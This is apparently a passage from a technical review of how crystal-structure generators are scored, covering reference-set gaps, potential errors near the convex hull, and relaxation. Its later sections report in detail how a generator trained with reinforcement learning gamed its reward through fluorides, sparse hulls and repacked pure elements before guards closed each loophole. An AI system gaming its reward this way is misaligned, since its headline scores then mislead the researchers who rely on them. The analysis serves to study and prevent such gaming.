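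Phases missing from the reference set can only make a structure look more stable than it is. The hull value is the lowest energy that any mixture of known phases can reach. Adding a phase allows more mixtures, which can lower that value or leave it unchanged. Every published hull is missing phases. *Space Group Conditional Flow Matching* (2025), which presents a generator built around crystal symmetry, acknowledges that its hull may not contain a single point of the true one.

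A gap in the reference set matters most when a generator reproduces the missing compound. Suppose AB is a known compound that the set lacks. If a generator outputs AB, the novelty test finds no match, so AB is scored as novel. It is also scored as stable, because the hull is too high without AB's entry and the crystal lies 0.50 eV per atom below it.

Betala and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same structures against MP-20 and against the far larger LeMat-Bulk, counting a structure as stable if it was at or below the hull.

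| Source | Novel: MP-20 | Novel: LeMat-Bulk | Stable: MP-20 | Stable: LeMat-Bulk | SUN: MP-20 | SUN: LeMat-Bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 83.1% | 70.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| PLaID++ | 63.9% | 24.2% | 27.2% | 6.4% | 11.3% | 0.9% |
| DiffCSP | 81.9% | 66.2% | 5.7% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Random enumeration | 96.6% | 94.5% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Known experimental crystals | 66.8% | 3.7% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 15.4% | 0.2% |

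DiffCSP had 103 stable, unique and novel (SUN) crystals when scored against MP-20, but one when scored against LeMat-Bulk. With LeMat-Bulk's fuller convex hull, the number of DiffCSP's unique crystals that counted as stable fell from 140 to 25, and LeMat-Bulk already contained 24 of those 25.

The last row is the most worrying because it contains no discoveries, yet its SUN against MP-20 is higher than that of any of the 12 generators. A generator trained only on MP-20 can't have memorised the rest of the Materials Project, but it can still produce known compounds, and a SUN of 10% against MP-20 could consist entirely of them.

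Betala and colleagues still see a use for MP-20 in comparing model designs trained on the same data. That seems right, since a model that generates a real stable compound missing from its training data has shown some skill, even though it hasn't discovered anything.

The gap between reference sets remains at the looser threshold of 0.1 eV per atom from the hull. After relaxation, 37.7% of MatterGen's crystals are unique, novel and within this threshold when the reference is MP-20, compared with 22.5% when it is LeMat-Bulk. Liu and colleagues got 34.6% for MatterGen with a 2023 version of the Materials Project as the reference for stability, though they also used a different potential.

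Differences in calculation methods can't explain all of this. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) describes an Alexandria hull that is substantially deeper than the Materials Project hull, even though both were computed with identical DFT settings. LeMat-Bulk has gaps too. If the energies stay the same, adding structures to a database can lower the SUN of a fixed set of crystals but never raise it, so a score from an older paper is best read as an upper limit.

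### Energies on two scales

A machine-learned potential approximately reproduces the DFT calculations it was trained on, so its energies depend on the settings of those calculations. The Materials Project, for example, combines two kinds of DFT calculation, one of which has an extra term for the electrons of certain metals, and applies corrections so that both can be used in the same hull. A potential trained on calculations with other settings, or on uncorrected energies, gives energies on a different scale. If an evaluator compares its energy for a candidate with a DFT hull, the resulting energy above hull includes the offset between the scales.

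Building the hull with the same potential removes much of the offset. Half of the error cancelled in the first section's example, but some errors cancel completely. Suppose a potential underestimates the energy of every A atom by 0.04 eV in every phase, including pure A. Three-quarters of the atoms in A₃B are A, so its energy is 0.03 eV per atom too low. The competing mixture contains the same atoms, so its energy is too low by the same amount, and A₃B stays 0.05 eV per atom above the potential's own hull. It would appear to be only 0.02 eV per atom above a DFT hull.

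DFT itself benefits from the same kind of cancellation. *Calibrating DFT formation enthalpy calculations by multi-fidelity machine learning* (2021) cites earlier work showing that DFT makes similar errors for similar compounds, so it can be used to compare their stability well even when the individual energies are inaccurate.

As the first section described, these self-consistent hulls identified stable crystals more accurately in tests by Betala and colleagues. The average error in energy above hull fell from 0.012 to 0.008 eV per atom for Orb-v3 and from 0.012 to 0.007 for UMA. The original errors were small, but they exceeded the test's cut-off of 0.01 eV per atom.

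Betala and colleagues also report that averaging the three potentials' predictions against the DFT hull gave an error of 0.035 eV per atom, worse than any of the three alone. This can't be correct if all the figures cover the same structures, because averaging predictions never gives a larger mean absolute error than that of the worst one. Self-consistent hulls also had an advantage for the individual potentials, so that finding doesn't depend on this figure.

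Averaging the potentials makes the strict threshold harder for known crystals to meet. A crystal in LeMat-Bulk can't lie below a hull that includes it, so each potential gives it a value of zero or more. The mean is zero only if the crystal lies on all three hulls. Among crystals from OQMD, a DFT database that feeds into LeMat-Bulk, 1.1% counted as stable by the mean, compared with 3.6% by UMA alone.

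Mismatched energy scales can also make stable crystals look unstable. *Space Group Conditional Flow Matching* compares new DFT energies with a Materials Project hull and warns that some of the new energies are slightly too high, so its stability rates may be too low.

### Why errors near the threshold matter most

Self-consistent hulls don't cancel an error that affects only one competitor. Suppose a potential gets A₃B and AB right but puts pure A 0.10 eV per atom too high. Half of the atoms in the competing mixture of AB and pure A are pure A, so the mixture's energy rises by 0.05, from −0.25 to −0.20 eV per atom. A₃B has the same energy, so it now counts as stable.

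*How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) reports errors of this kind in the energies of pure elements, large enough to distort its ranking of 12 machine-learned potentials (MLIPs). It also finds that two DFT databases disagree by 0.006 to 0.008 eV per atom, so a cut-off of exactly zero is finer than DFT can resolve.

The standard test for potentials is Matbench Discovery, which has them classify hypothetical crystals as stable or unstable. According to *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget* (2025), the test has 257,487 structures and treats DFT results as correct. *ILMlip* (2026) puts the leader's F1 score at 0.935. *MatRIS* (2026) reports 0.847 in the category that restricts training data.

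A model can rank high on the leaderboard without being highly accurate on stability. *FACTO* (2026) explains that the combined score also counts how well a model predicts the geometry of relaxed crystals and thermal conductivity. *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget* attributes its model's high rank mainly to thermal conductivity.

An F1 score of 0.935 can overstate a model's accuracy near the hull because it includes many easy cases far from it. *CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited 65 models from the leaderboard and examined the crystals predicted to lie within 0.005 eV per atom of the hull. For potentials trained on data derived from the Materials Project, only 19% to 46% of those crystals were stable.

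More crystals lie just above the hull than just below it, so fewer than half of those near the hull are stable. In the Matbench Discovery set, 1.6 times as many lie in the first 0.025 eV above the hull as in the first 0.025 eV below. If there are 160 crystals just above the hull and 100 just below, a potential that puts a quarter of each group on the wrong side moves 40 unstable crystals into the stable group and 25 stable ones out. It then labels 115 crystals stable, and 40 of them are not.

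Kang and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a crystal is stable when a model places it at energy t above the hull:

P(stable) = Φ((b − κs² − t)/s)

Here b is the model's average error (positive if its energies are too high), s is the spread of its errors, κ describes how quickly the number of candidates grows with energy, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio of 1.6 implies that κ is about 19 per eV. If a model's average error is zero, a crystal it predicts to lie exactly on the hull has a 32% chance of being stable when the spread is 0.025 eV, and a 17% chance when the spread is 0.05 eV. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' actual results.

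The imbalance is much greater for generated crystals. In the benchmark by Betala and colleagues, 900 of MatterGen's structures lay between 0 and 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, and 12 lay at or below it. If the potentials wrongly moved just 1% of the 900 to or below the hull, they would create nine false stable crystals, compared with 12 counted in all. SUN at the strict threshold therefore depends heavily on errors that a low average error can hide. *FP-DeErr* (2026) similarly notes that when a material's competing phases differ by only a few thousandths of an eV per atom, a low average error doesn't show that a potential has found the right phase.

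Matbench Discovery scores may also overstate the accuracy of the newest potentials. Kang and colleagues found that 99.4% of the benchmark's distinct structures have a counterpart in Alexandria, which supplied training data for these potentials. They therefore made 8,000 new candidates by swapping ions in known crystals, 83% of which had no counterpart in Alexandria. They used eight potentials to forecast what share of the candidates would be stable, calibrated each forecast on the old test set, and then ran DFT on a random sample.

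Of 1,984 candidates with results, 113 (5.7%) were stable. All eight forecasts were too high, by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. The excess remained among candidates with no counterpart in Alexandria, so memorisation can't explain it. Kang and colleagues attribute the excess to differences between the new candidates and the old ones. The potentials still ranked the candidates well, and a few hundred new DFT results were enough to correct the forecasts. Generated crystals probably differ from the test set at least as much, but groups rarely recalibrate a potential on them before computing SUN.

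These errors matter less at a threshold of 0.1 eV per atom, because most of them are much smaller than that. Liu and colleagues used DFT to check 1,000 crystals from MatterGen and 1,000 from their own model. MatterGen's SUN fell from 34.6% with a potential to 30.8% with DFT, while their own model's rose from 45.2% to 48.1%.

### Formation energy as a substitute

Some scores use formation energy instead of the hull, which means they compare a crystal only with its pure elements. Zhou and colleagues' criterion from the first section, a formation energy below zero, is an example. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) contrasts this with decomposition energy, which compares a compound with everything its atoms could form. For a stable compound, decomposition energy is how far the compound lies below the hull drawn without it.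 If A₃B had an energy of −0.30 eV per atom, its formation energy would be −0.30 but its decomposition energy only −0.05. A small relative error in the formation energy can therefore reverse the sign of the decomposition energy.

Crystal-GFN is an extreme case in the benchmark. It builds a crystal by choosing its symmetry, composition and cell in turn, and learns from a reward instead of imitating a dataset. Betala and colleagues describe it as over-optimised for formation energy.

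| Source | Mean formation energy (eV per atom) | Mean energy above hull (eV per atom) | Implied mean hull energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal-GFN | −1.34 | 2.05 | −3.39 |
| MatterGen | −0.71 | 0.17 | −0.88 |
| Known experimental crystals | −1.10 | 0.18 | −1.28 |

Of the 12 generators, Crystal-GFN has the lowest mean formation energy, lower even than that of the known crystals, but also the highest mean energy above hull. The last column, formation energy minus energy above hull, shows that Crystal-GFN generates compositions where the known compounds have very low energies. Betala and colleagues note that formation energy favours strongly bonded, electronegative compositions. At such compositions, a poor arrangement of atoms can have much lower energy than the pure elements and still be far higher in energy than the compounds that would actually form.

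The problem does not show up when structures are scored against MP-20. There, 143 of Crystal-GFN's structures count as stable, unique and novel (SUN), the second-highest result among the 12 generators. After relaxation the number rises to 389, or 15.6%, the highest of all. Against LeMat-Bulk, the number is zero both before and after relaxation. The 389 structures probably lie in sparse hulls, which are built from only a few known competing phases, and a generator trained on its own score can learn to produce structures in such hulls.

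### Is it fair to relax structures before scoring them?

The first section showed that far more of ADiT's structures count as stable when UMA relaxes them first. The table shows how relaxation changes other results in the benchmark, with UMA as the only potential and LeMat-Bulk as the reference. LLaMat3-CIF is a language model that writes crystal files.

| Source | Valid: before → after | Stable: before → after | SUN: before → after | mSUN: before → after |
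|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADiT | 90.6% → 98.8% | 0.1% → 17.6% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 0.9% → 10.0% |
| MatterGen | 95.7% → 95.9% | 1.3% → 4.5% | 0.1% → 0.8% | 14.2% → 21.7% |
| LLaMat3-CIF | 15.4% → 69.8% | 0.0% → 0.7% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.2% → 12.1% |
| Random enumeration | 97.0% → 98.5% | 0.1% → 0.8% | 0.1% → 0.5% | 13.1% → 26.5% |
| Known experimental crystals | 96.9% → 97.0% | 4.0% → 10.7% | 0.2% → 0.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

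For ADiT the higher stable share seems mostly fair. Relaxation with UMA moved its atoms by about 0.3 Å, and atoms in a real crystal would settle into place on their own, so a chemist deciding whether a proposed crystal is worth making has little reason to care about that distance. The gain in stability also produced few false discoveries. After relaxation ADiT had 441 stable crystals, of which 413 were unique, and only 16 of those were not already in LeMat-Bulk.

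The case for LLaMat3-CIF is much weaker. Five in six of its crystals had atoms less than 0.7 Å apart, closer than in any real crystal. UMA pushed the atoms apart, and mSUN rose from 0.2% to 12.1%. The language model supplied a formula and a rough starting point, but UMA mostly determined the final arrangement. A score after relaxation therefore measures the generator and the potential together. After relaxation, random enumeration has a higher mSUN than any of the 12 generators, though CHGNet had already filtered the enumerated crystals.

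Some of the gain is artificial. The mSUN of the known crystals almost tripled even though they were already relaxed with DFT. The share that counted as novel rose from 3.7% to 13.6%, so UMA must have changed some of them enough that StructureMatcher no longer matched them to the originals.

Relaxed candidates may also look too stable when they are compared with the hull. Betala and colleagues describe calculating UMA energies for the LeMat-Bulk structures, but they don't mention relaxing them with UMA first. If they didn't, UMA moved each candidate to its lowest nearby energy while the LeMat-Bulk structures stayed slightly above theirs. The results for the OQMD crystals fit this explanation. LeMat-Bulk includes all of these crystals, yet relaxing them raised the share scored as stable from 3.6% to 6.3% and caused four to be counted as SUN "discoveries". Relaxing the LeMat-Bulk structures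 with the same potential would remove this advantage.

Relaxation can also miss stable crystals, because it stops at the nearest energy minimum even if a lower one lies close by. When Kang and colleagues relaxed 461 candidates again from disturbed starting positions, the estimated stable share of their sample rose by 0.7 percentage points.

### Does 0.1 eV per atom identify materials that can be made?

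People use the looser threshold on the assumption that laboratories can often make crystals slightly above the hull. The known experimental crystals provide a rough test. Measured against the LeMat-Bulk hull, 65.4% of them lie within 0.1 eV per atom, and 31.5% are valid but lie higher. After relaxation with UMA, 30.1% are still above the threshold. A filter at 0.1 eV per atom would therefore have rejected almost a third of these materials, although people have made all of them.

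The threshold does not cause all of these failures. Some of the crystals may be ordered approximations of disordered materials, some may form only at high temperature or pressure, and the potentials may give wrong energies for others. But the same problems affect generated crystals, so a filter would wrongly reject some of them too.

The threshold also accepts many crystals that may never be made. About 30% of the crystals sampled from Alexandria and 34% of those from OQMD, two databases consisting largely of computed candidates, lie within it. Known materials pass about twice as often, so passing is only weak evidence that a crystal can be made. PLaID++'s crystals pass more often than known materials, at 74.0%, but that doesn't show they are easier to make. Some crystals within the threshold aren't even metastable, because a slight push would make their atoms slide into another arrangement.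 Identifying these crystals requires calculating their vibrations.

A stricter cut-off would accept fewer doubtful crystals, but it would also reject more real ones and make errors in the potentials matter again. Because the tolerance varies so much with chemistry, comparing each candidate with known materials of the same chemical family would make more sense.

Even that comparison would be one-sided, because databases record crystals that people have made but rarely the attempts that failed. The MatterGen team did report its failures, but one success in four attempts is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 1% to 80%.

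## What happens when a generator is trained to raise its score?

The scoring errors described so far raise any generator's score a little, but training a generator on the score can magnify them. The generator may then get a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of score gaming for crystals. Five rewards in a row led the generator to score well without producing better materials. With the fifth, mSUN rose from 13.4% to 37.6%, but more than half of the crystals counted in the 37.6% were pure elements in new packings. One more rule removed nearly all of these, and mSUN reached 45.5%.

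### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, the score that training tries to raise is called the reward. It can be any number that software can compute from a finished crystal.

*Open Materials Generation with Inference-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Höllmer and Martiniani, 2026) describes this kind of training for a generator that builds a crystal in many small steps. At each step, the model picks the next version of the unfinished crystal at random, with some versions more likely than others. These probabilities are the policy, and training changes them. The reward comes only when the crystal is finished, so every step gets the same credit or blame, whether or not it affected the result.

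A reward of −0.05 means little by itself, because the training also needs to know what reward to expect. Older methods often train a second neural network to predict this. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to improve mathematical reasoning in language models, compares crystals with each other instead. The generator makes a group of K crystals from the same starting point, and each gets an advantage:

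Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the reward is minus the energy above hull, four crystals that lie 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 eV per atom above the hull get rewards of 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.25. These rewards have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.094.

| Crystal | Energy above hull (eV per atom) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
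| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.07 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.53 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.60 |

Training makes the steps that led to crystals 1 and 2 more likely and those that led to crystal 4 less likely. Crystal 3 has no effect.

The advantages depend only on differences within the group. If all four energies were ten times smaller, the advantages would be the same, even though the energy differences might then be no larger than the potential's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups whose members have nearly equal scores.

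Clipping and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keep the model from changing too fast. With clipping, once an update has made a rewarded choice 20% more likely than it was when the model generated the group, making it even more likely doesn't improve the training objective. The KL penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before reinforcement learning began.

### A generator that can be rewarded for its choice of elements

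Prakash and colleagues trained OMatG, a generator from *Open Materials Generation with Stochastic Interpolants* (Höllmer, Egg and colleagues, 2025). It starts with atoms at random positions in a random cell and gradually adjusts the positions and the cell towards a plausible crystal. Elements can't change gradually, because an atom can't be halfway between magnesium and zinc. Instead, every atom starts with its element masked, and the model fills in the elements one at a time.

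At each step of length Δt, a masked atom takes an element with probability Δt/(1 − t), where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This schedule is fixed. The neural network decides only which element the atom takes, so the schedule cancels when the training compares the updated model with the old one:

ratio = (updated probability of the chosen element) ÷ (old probability of the chosen element)

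If the old model gave magnesium a probability of 0.20 for some atom, and the crystal scored well, raising that probability improves the training objective up to 0.24. Clipping removes any gain from raising it further.

Earlier work on similar generators had held the elements fixed, treated them as continuous quantities or decoded them afterwards from another representation. Prakash and colleagues call their version OMatGRPO and believe it is the first to apply GRPO directly to each choice of element in a crystal generator of this kind. Composition largely determines whether a crystal can be stable, so training the element choices this way gives the reward much more influence over the output and makes errors in the reward easier to exploit.

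Each round of training used four groups of 16 crystals, and a full run lasted 750 rounds, or about eight hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

### The first four exploits

**Atoms that barely move.** The earliest reward measured how little a crystal's atoms moved when a potential relaxed it. The same distance is used to judge ordinary generators, but it contains no information about energy. A crystal can have almost no force on its atoms and still lie far above the hull. Under a loose relaxation, the model learned to make crystals whose atoms barely moved but whose energies were implausible. Under a stricter relaxation, the rewards within a group differed by only 0.045 Å, which was no more than noise, and learning stopped. Prakash and colleagues then switched to a reward based on energy.

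**Tightly bound fluorides.** The next reward was formation energy, which measures a crystal's energy relative only to its pure elements. Fluorine bonds strongly to most metals, so fluorides have very low formation energies. Over 350 rounds, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing ytterbium from 1% to 73%. The model converged on compounds such as DyMgF₂ and Cs₂LiYbF₆.

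The median formation energy reached −2.31 eV per atom, an excellent score, but the median energy above hull was 1.08 eV per atom, the worst of the runs compared. Other fluorides of the same elements would have had far lower energies. Crystal-GFN, which also learned from a reward, failed in the same way in the previous section's benchmark. Prakash and colleagues replaced formation energy with energy above hull in the reward.

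**Lithium oxides far below the hull.** The third reward was minus the energy above hull, with no limit, so it was positive for any crystal below the hull and increased with depth. The model moved towards a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions that the potential placed far below its own hull. Prakash and colleagues attribute this depth to errors in the potential and to the small number of competing phases at those compositions.

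A hypothetical group of four crystals shows how much damage one such crystal can do. The first has a false energy of 2 eV per atom below the hull, the second is actually on the hull, and the other two are slightly above it.

| Energy above hull (eV per atom) | Advantage with no limit | Advantage if the reward stops at the hull |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | +1.73 | +0.90 |
| 0 | −0.52 | +0.90 |
| 0.05 | −0.58 | −0.30 |
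| 0.10 | −0.63 | −1.51 |

With no limit on the reward, the false crystal raises the average so much that training penalizes the truly stable crystal almost as much as the one at 0.10. Prakash and colleagues fixed this by giving every crystal on or below the hull a reward of zero, no matter how far below the hull it was.

**Oxygen–fluorine compounds on sparse hulls.** The limit removed the reward for depth below the hull, but a crystal could still reach the hull easily where there were few competing phases. The fourth reward also still included a geometry term. Over 750 rounds, the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 11% to 59%, as the model increasingly generated compounds of only oxygen and fluorine, such as F₁₇O₃. These compounds were above the hull but close to it, because few known phases defined the hull there.

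Prakash and colleagues tried to stop the drift with a KL penalty on the choice of elements. It made no visible difference, and the fluorine share in a separate test sample still rose from 12% to 60%. They conclude that protection has to be part of the reward itself. The test was fairly weak, though, because the penalty had a weight of 0.005, while the final run used 0.05 for the same choices. A stronger penalty might have slowed the drift, but it would also have held back useful changes, since a KL penalty discourages good and bad departures alike.

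A guard, a rule added to the reward to close a known exploit, did work. Prakash and colleagues gave a crystal no credit if fewer than 12 reference phases made from its elements were within 0.001 eV per atom of the hull. The fluorine share fell from 12% to 7%, and oxides rich in copper and silver replaced the oxygen–fluorine compounds. The median number of reference phases stayed near 32, whereas it had dropped to 3 without the guard.

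### Repacked elements

The new guard led to the fifth exploit. It gave any crystal on a sparse hull an advantage of zero and left it out of the group's average. This was sensible, since a stability claim based on a few phases is unreliable but not necessarily wrong.

But zero is a good result in GRPO. GRPO averages within the group, so some of the other crystals must score below average, however good they are. Suppose that crystal 4 in the first table abstains. The other three have energies of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, and their advantages become +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training now penalizes crystal 3, even though it is within the usual threshold for metastability, and does not penalize crystal 4. As training makes penalized crystals less likely, crystals that are never penalized can become more likely.

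The easiest way for the generator to reach sparse hulls is to produce pure elements. A hull for one element has only one composition and usually one or two near-hull references, so every single-element crystal resulted in an abstention. During training, the share of crystals on sparse hulls rose from 19% to 58%, and almost all of the increase came from single-element crystals.

These crystals score well on mSUN too. Magnesium atoms normally stack in a hexagonal pattern, but the model proposed magnesium in the face-centred cubic pattern found in copper. Different packings of a metal often have nearly the same energy. One repacked copper crystal with 12 atoms in its cell lay only 0.007 eV per atom above the hull. The structure matcher finds no copy of the packing in the reference set, so the crystal counts as novel. Close-packed layers can stack in infinitely many orders, so the model can keep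 producing crystals that count as unique.

Without a guard against this, mSUN nearly tripled, but 502 of the 939 crystals in the mSUN set (53.5%) were single elements. The number of compounds rose by only a third, from 329 to 437 out of 2,500.

A second experiment is evidence against the idea that the generator simply learned to produce single-element crystals from its training data. Prakash and colleagues took a model trained on Alexandria, a database about twenty times larger than MP-20. Before reinforcement learning, none of the 1,000 crystals it generated was a single element that passed mSUN, and afterwards 104 were. Doubling the group size for the MP-20 model, while keeping the total number of crystals the same, raised the count from 253 to 307 per 1,000.

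The fix was to penalise single elements instead of leaving them unscored. In the final run, only 4 of 1,138 mSUN crystals were single elements. An earlier version of the guarded reward, run with three random seeds, left between 2 and 15 single elements per 1,000 generated crystals. Single elements did return during training, briefly making up 27% of the model's output, before the penalty reduced them again.

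### Did anyone already exclude pure elements?

Prakash and colleagues checked three widely used ways of computing mSUN or SUN: LeMat-GenBench, MatterGen's evaluation code and the definition used for Chemeleon2. All three accept repacked elements. When they ran the first 20 through MatterGen's code, it classified 16 as stable, unique and novel.

Other groups had noticed problems with single-element crystals earlier. *FlowMM* (2024), which introduced a generator of that name, reported that several models produced such crystals below the hull. It called this a numerical error, because the stable forms of the elements are already known, and did not count the crystals as stable. *CrystalDiT* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) excluded all single-element crystals from its uniqueness and novelty counts but still divided by all 10,000 generated crystals, so each single-element crystal counted as a failure.

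The exclusion appears in an appendix with no explanation. Others had little reason to copy it before training enlarged the loophole, because pure elements hardly affect the scores of most generators not trained on the metric. MatterGen's released base model had no pure elements in its mSUN set from 1,024 crystals. Chemeleon2, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had 87 in 10,000, and 28 of those were copies of one packing of potassium.

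### The reward that held

The final reward first relaxes each crystal with the potential UMA, then combines four terms:

r = −1 + c × (r_stab + r_new + 1) + 0.4 × r_div

- **Stability, r_stab**, is minus the energy above hull, limited to between −1 and 0. It is set to −1 for a single element, and also for any crystal more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull, which Prakash and colleagues treat as an error in the potential.
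- **Novelty and uniqueness, r_new**, is 1 for a crystal that matches nothing in the MP-20 training set and no earlier crystal in the batch, and 0 for one that fails both tests. A crystal that passes one test gets partial credit, depending on how far it is from its nearest match.
- **Repetition, c**, is 1 if at most three crystals in a group share a composition, and falls to 0 when six do.
- **Diversity, r_div**, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a crystal helps the batch match the range of compositions in MP-20.

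Crystals on sparse hulls still abstain, unless they are single elements.

A new, unrepeated compound that is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull and moderately diverse (r_div = 0.5) gets a reward of −1 + (−0.05 + 1 + 1) + 0.2 = 1.15. A single element with the same properties gets −1 + (−1 + 1 + 1) + 0.2 = 0.20. The element keeps its credit for novelty, but the guard works because 0.20 is far below the reward for an ordinary new compound in the same group.

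The rule for crystals far below the hull could teach the model to avoid a real compound that lies that far down and was missing from the reference set. Prakash and colleagues use the rule because the hull was built with the same potential, so they regard a value that far below it as a failure of the potential and not a realistic discovery.

The diversity term addresses a different failure, called mode collapse. Without the term, the model narrowed its output to a few elements. Other groups training crystal generators have also had to counter this problem. The model isn't exploiting an error here, since the scores may be accurate, but a generator that keeps producing the same chemistry is of little use.

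### How much of the gain is real?

Prakash and colleagues used LeMat-GenBench to score 2,500 relaxed crystals from each run. A crystal passed only if at least two of the benchmark's three potentials placed it within 0.1 eV per atom of their own hulls. These figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark scores for unrelaxed crystals in earlier sections.

The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares and leaves out every crystal with fewer than 12 reference phases. For best-of-N, Prakash and colleagues generated 47,795 crystals with the untrained model (the model before reinforcement learning) and kept the 2,500 with the best stability rewards.

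| Run | mSUN | Single elements in it | Compounds in it | On well-referenced hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.4% (336) | 7 | 329 | 263 |
| Final reward without the single-element guard | 37.6% (939) | 502 | 437 | 344 |
| Final reward | 45.5% (1,138) | 4 | 1,134 | 871 |
| Final reward without the novelty and uniqueness term | 39.3% (982) | 20 | 962 | 844 |
| All sparse hulls penalised | 33.6% (841) | 1 | 840 | 811 |
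| Best-of-N | 7.7% (192) | 0 | 192 | 192 |
| Elements frozen | 9.8% (245) | 1 | 244 | 215 |
| Chemeleon2 | 36.6% (915) | 9 | 906 | 843 |

Under the strictest count, which includes only crystals on well-referenced hulls, the model trained with the final reward still has 3.3 times as many mSUN crystals as the untrained one. But its lead over Chemeleon2 shrinks to 28 crystals, which is small enough to be chance, so nearly all of its nine-point lead in mSUN comes from sparse hulls.

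The reward and the benchmark both check novelty and uniqueness. When Prakash and colleagues removed the novelty and uniqueness term from the reward, mSUN was still 39.3%, so about 80% of the improvement did not depend on it. On well-referenced hulls, the term made almost no difference (844 crystals without it, 871 with it). The benchmark also tests novelty against LeMat-Bulk, a harder test than the MP-20 set used in training.

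The overlap in stability is harder to remove, and removing the novelty term doesn't address it. UMA supplied the energies for the reward and is also one of the three potentials in the benchmark, and both hulls use the same reference data.

### The two controls

Best-of-N generates many crystals and keeps the best, which tests whether training is needed at all. It used about as many crystals as a training run, which generates 48,000 (750 × 64). Its mSUN was only 7.7%, because most of the selected crystals were already known. Of the valid ones, 11.5% were novel, compared with 82.1% for the untrained model.

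This comparison is unfair to selection, because the selection ignored novelty, which the trained model's reward included. At the untrained model's rate of 13.4%, about 6,400 of the 47,795 crystals should have passed mSUN, before allowing for repeats. A selection that also checked novelty and uniqueness could probably have filled most of its 2,500 places with them and beaten the trained model. Training still has a practical advantage, since selection requires generating and relaxing about 19 crystals for each one kept, while the trained model produces good ones at a higher rate.

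In the second control, training could change only the positions and the cell, and the elements came from the untrained model. mSUN ended at 9.8%, below its starting value. Prakash and colleagues infer that most of the gain comes from choosing better elements, which seems likely. But this control used a simpler reward, with only the stability term and its guards, and the share of its valid crystals that were metastable still fell from 27.2% to 18.7%. Because training reduced the stability it was meant to improve, this run is weak evidence about how well geometry training could work. Höllmer and Martiniani did lower the energies of OMatG's crystals with fixed compositions, so the approach can succeed.

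### Checking the energies with DFT

A model trained on a potential may learn to produce crystals whose energies the potential gets wrong. Prakash and colleagues therefore checked 88 crystals from several runs with DFT, which was not part of any reward. Of the 67 crystals with well-referenced hulls, DFT and the UMA potential agreed for 63 on whether the energy above hull was within 0.1 eV per atom. The average difference between the two methods was 0.016 eV per atom.

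Only 22 of the 67 crystals came from the final model. UMA and DFT agreed on 20 of those, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 71% to 99%. Agreement doesn't always mean that a crystal is metastable. Co₁₀Ho counts as an agreement because its UMA value of 0.101 eV per atom and its DFT value of 0.283 are both above the threshold. The final model's worst clear failure was F₃O₂Rb, which went from 0.079 with UMA to 0.190 with DFT. It contains both oxygen and fluorine, like the compounds in the fourth exploit.

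DFT agreed with UMA on 19 of the other 21 crystals, which lie on sparse hulls. That supports UMA's energies, but it can't show whether the crystals are metastable, because the DFT hull is missing the same competing phases. Determining that would require computing those phases. Sparse hulls account for 23.5% of the final model's mSUN crystals, so that share of the headline score remains unconfirmed.

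Whether a crystal counts as sparse or well-referenced also depends on which hull is used. Prakash and colleagues counted phases on UMA's hull. On the DFT hull, 9 of the 22 "well-referenced" crystals from the final model had fewer than 12 phases. One of them, LuPr₂Sm₅, had only four, and its DFT energy was just above the threshold.

### What training did not improve

After training, the share of generated crystals that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%. Prakash and colleagues don't explain the fall. It doesn't inflate mSUN, which counts invalid crystals as failures, but it means that many crystals pass the reward's own checks and then fail the benchmark's.

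The strict SUN count did not improve. Eight of the untrained model's 2,500 crystals were unique, novel and on or below the hull, compared with seven of the trained model's. Best-of-N had 72, despite doing so badly on mSUN, and Chemeleon2 had 36.

The reward helps explain why training produced many more new crystals near the hull but no more on it. Moving a crystal from 0.05 eV per atom above the hull down to the hull adds only 0.05 to its reward, while being new and unrepeated can add as much as 1. A novel crystal slightly above the hull therefore gets a much higher reward than a known one exactly on it.

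The trained model also moved to a different kind of chemistry. Among valid crystals, the average formation energy went from −0.73 to −0.06 eV per atom, so the typical crystal is barely more stable than a heap of its pure elements. Subtracting the average energy above hull shows what happened to the hull beneath them:

| | Formation energy (eV per atom) | Energy above hull (eV per atom) | Implied hull energy (eV per atom) |
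|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −0.733 | 0.192 | −0.925 |
| Trained model | −0.055 | 0.070 | −0.125 |

A crystal with no binding has a formation energy of zero. With a metastability threshold of 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, such a crystal would lie 0.925 above it at the untrained model's typical composition, but only 0.125 above it at the trained model's. A shallow hull makes metastability easy to reach even when there are plenty of reference phases, and none of the guards detects a shallow hull.

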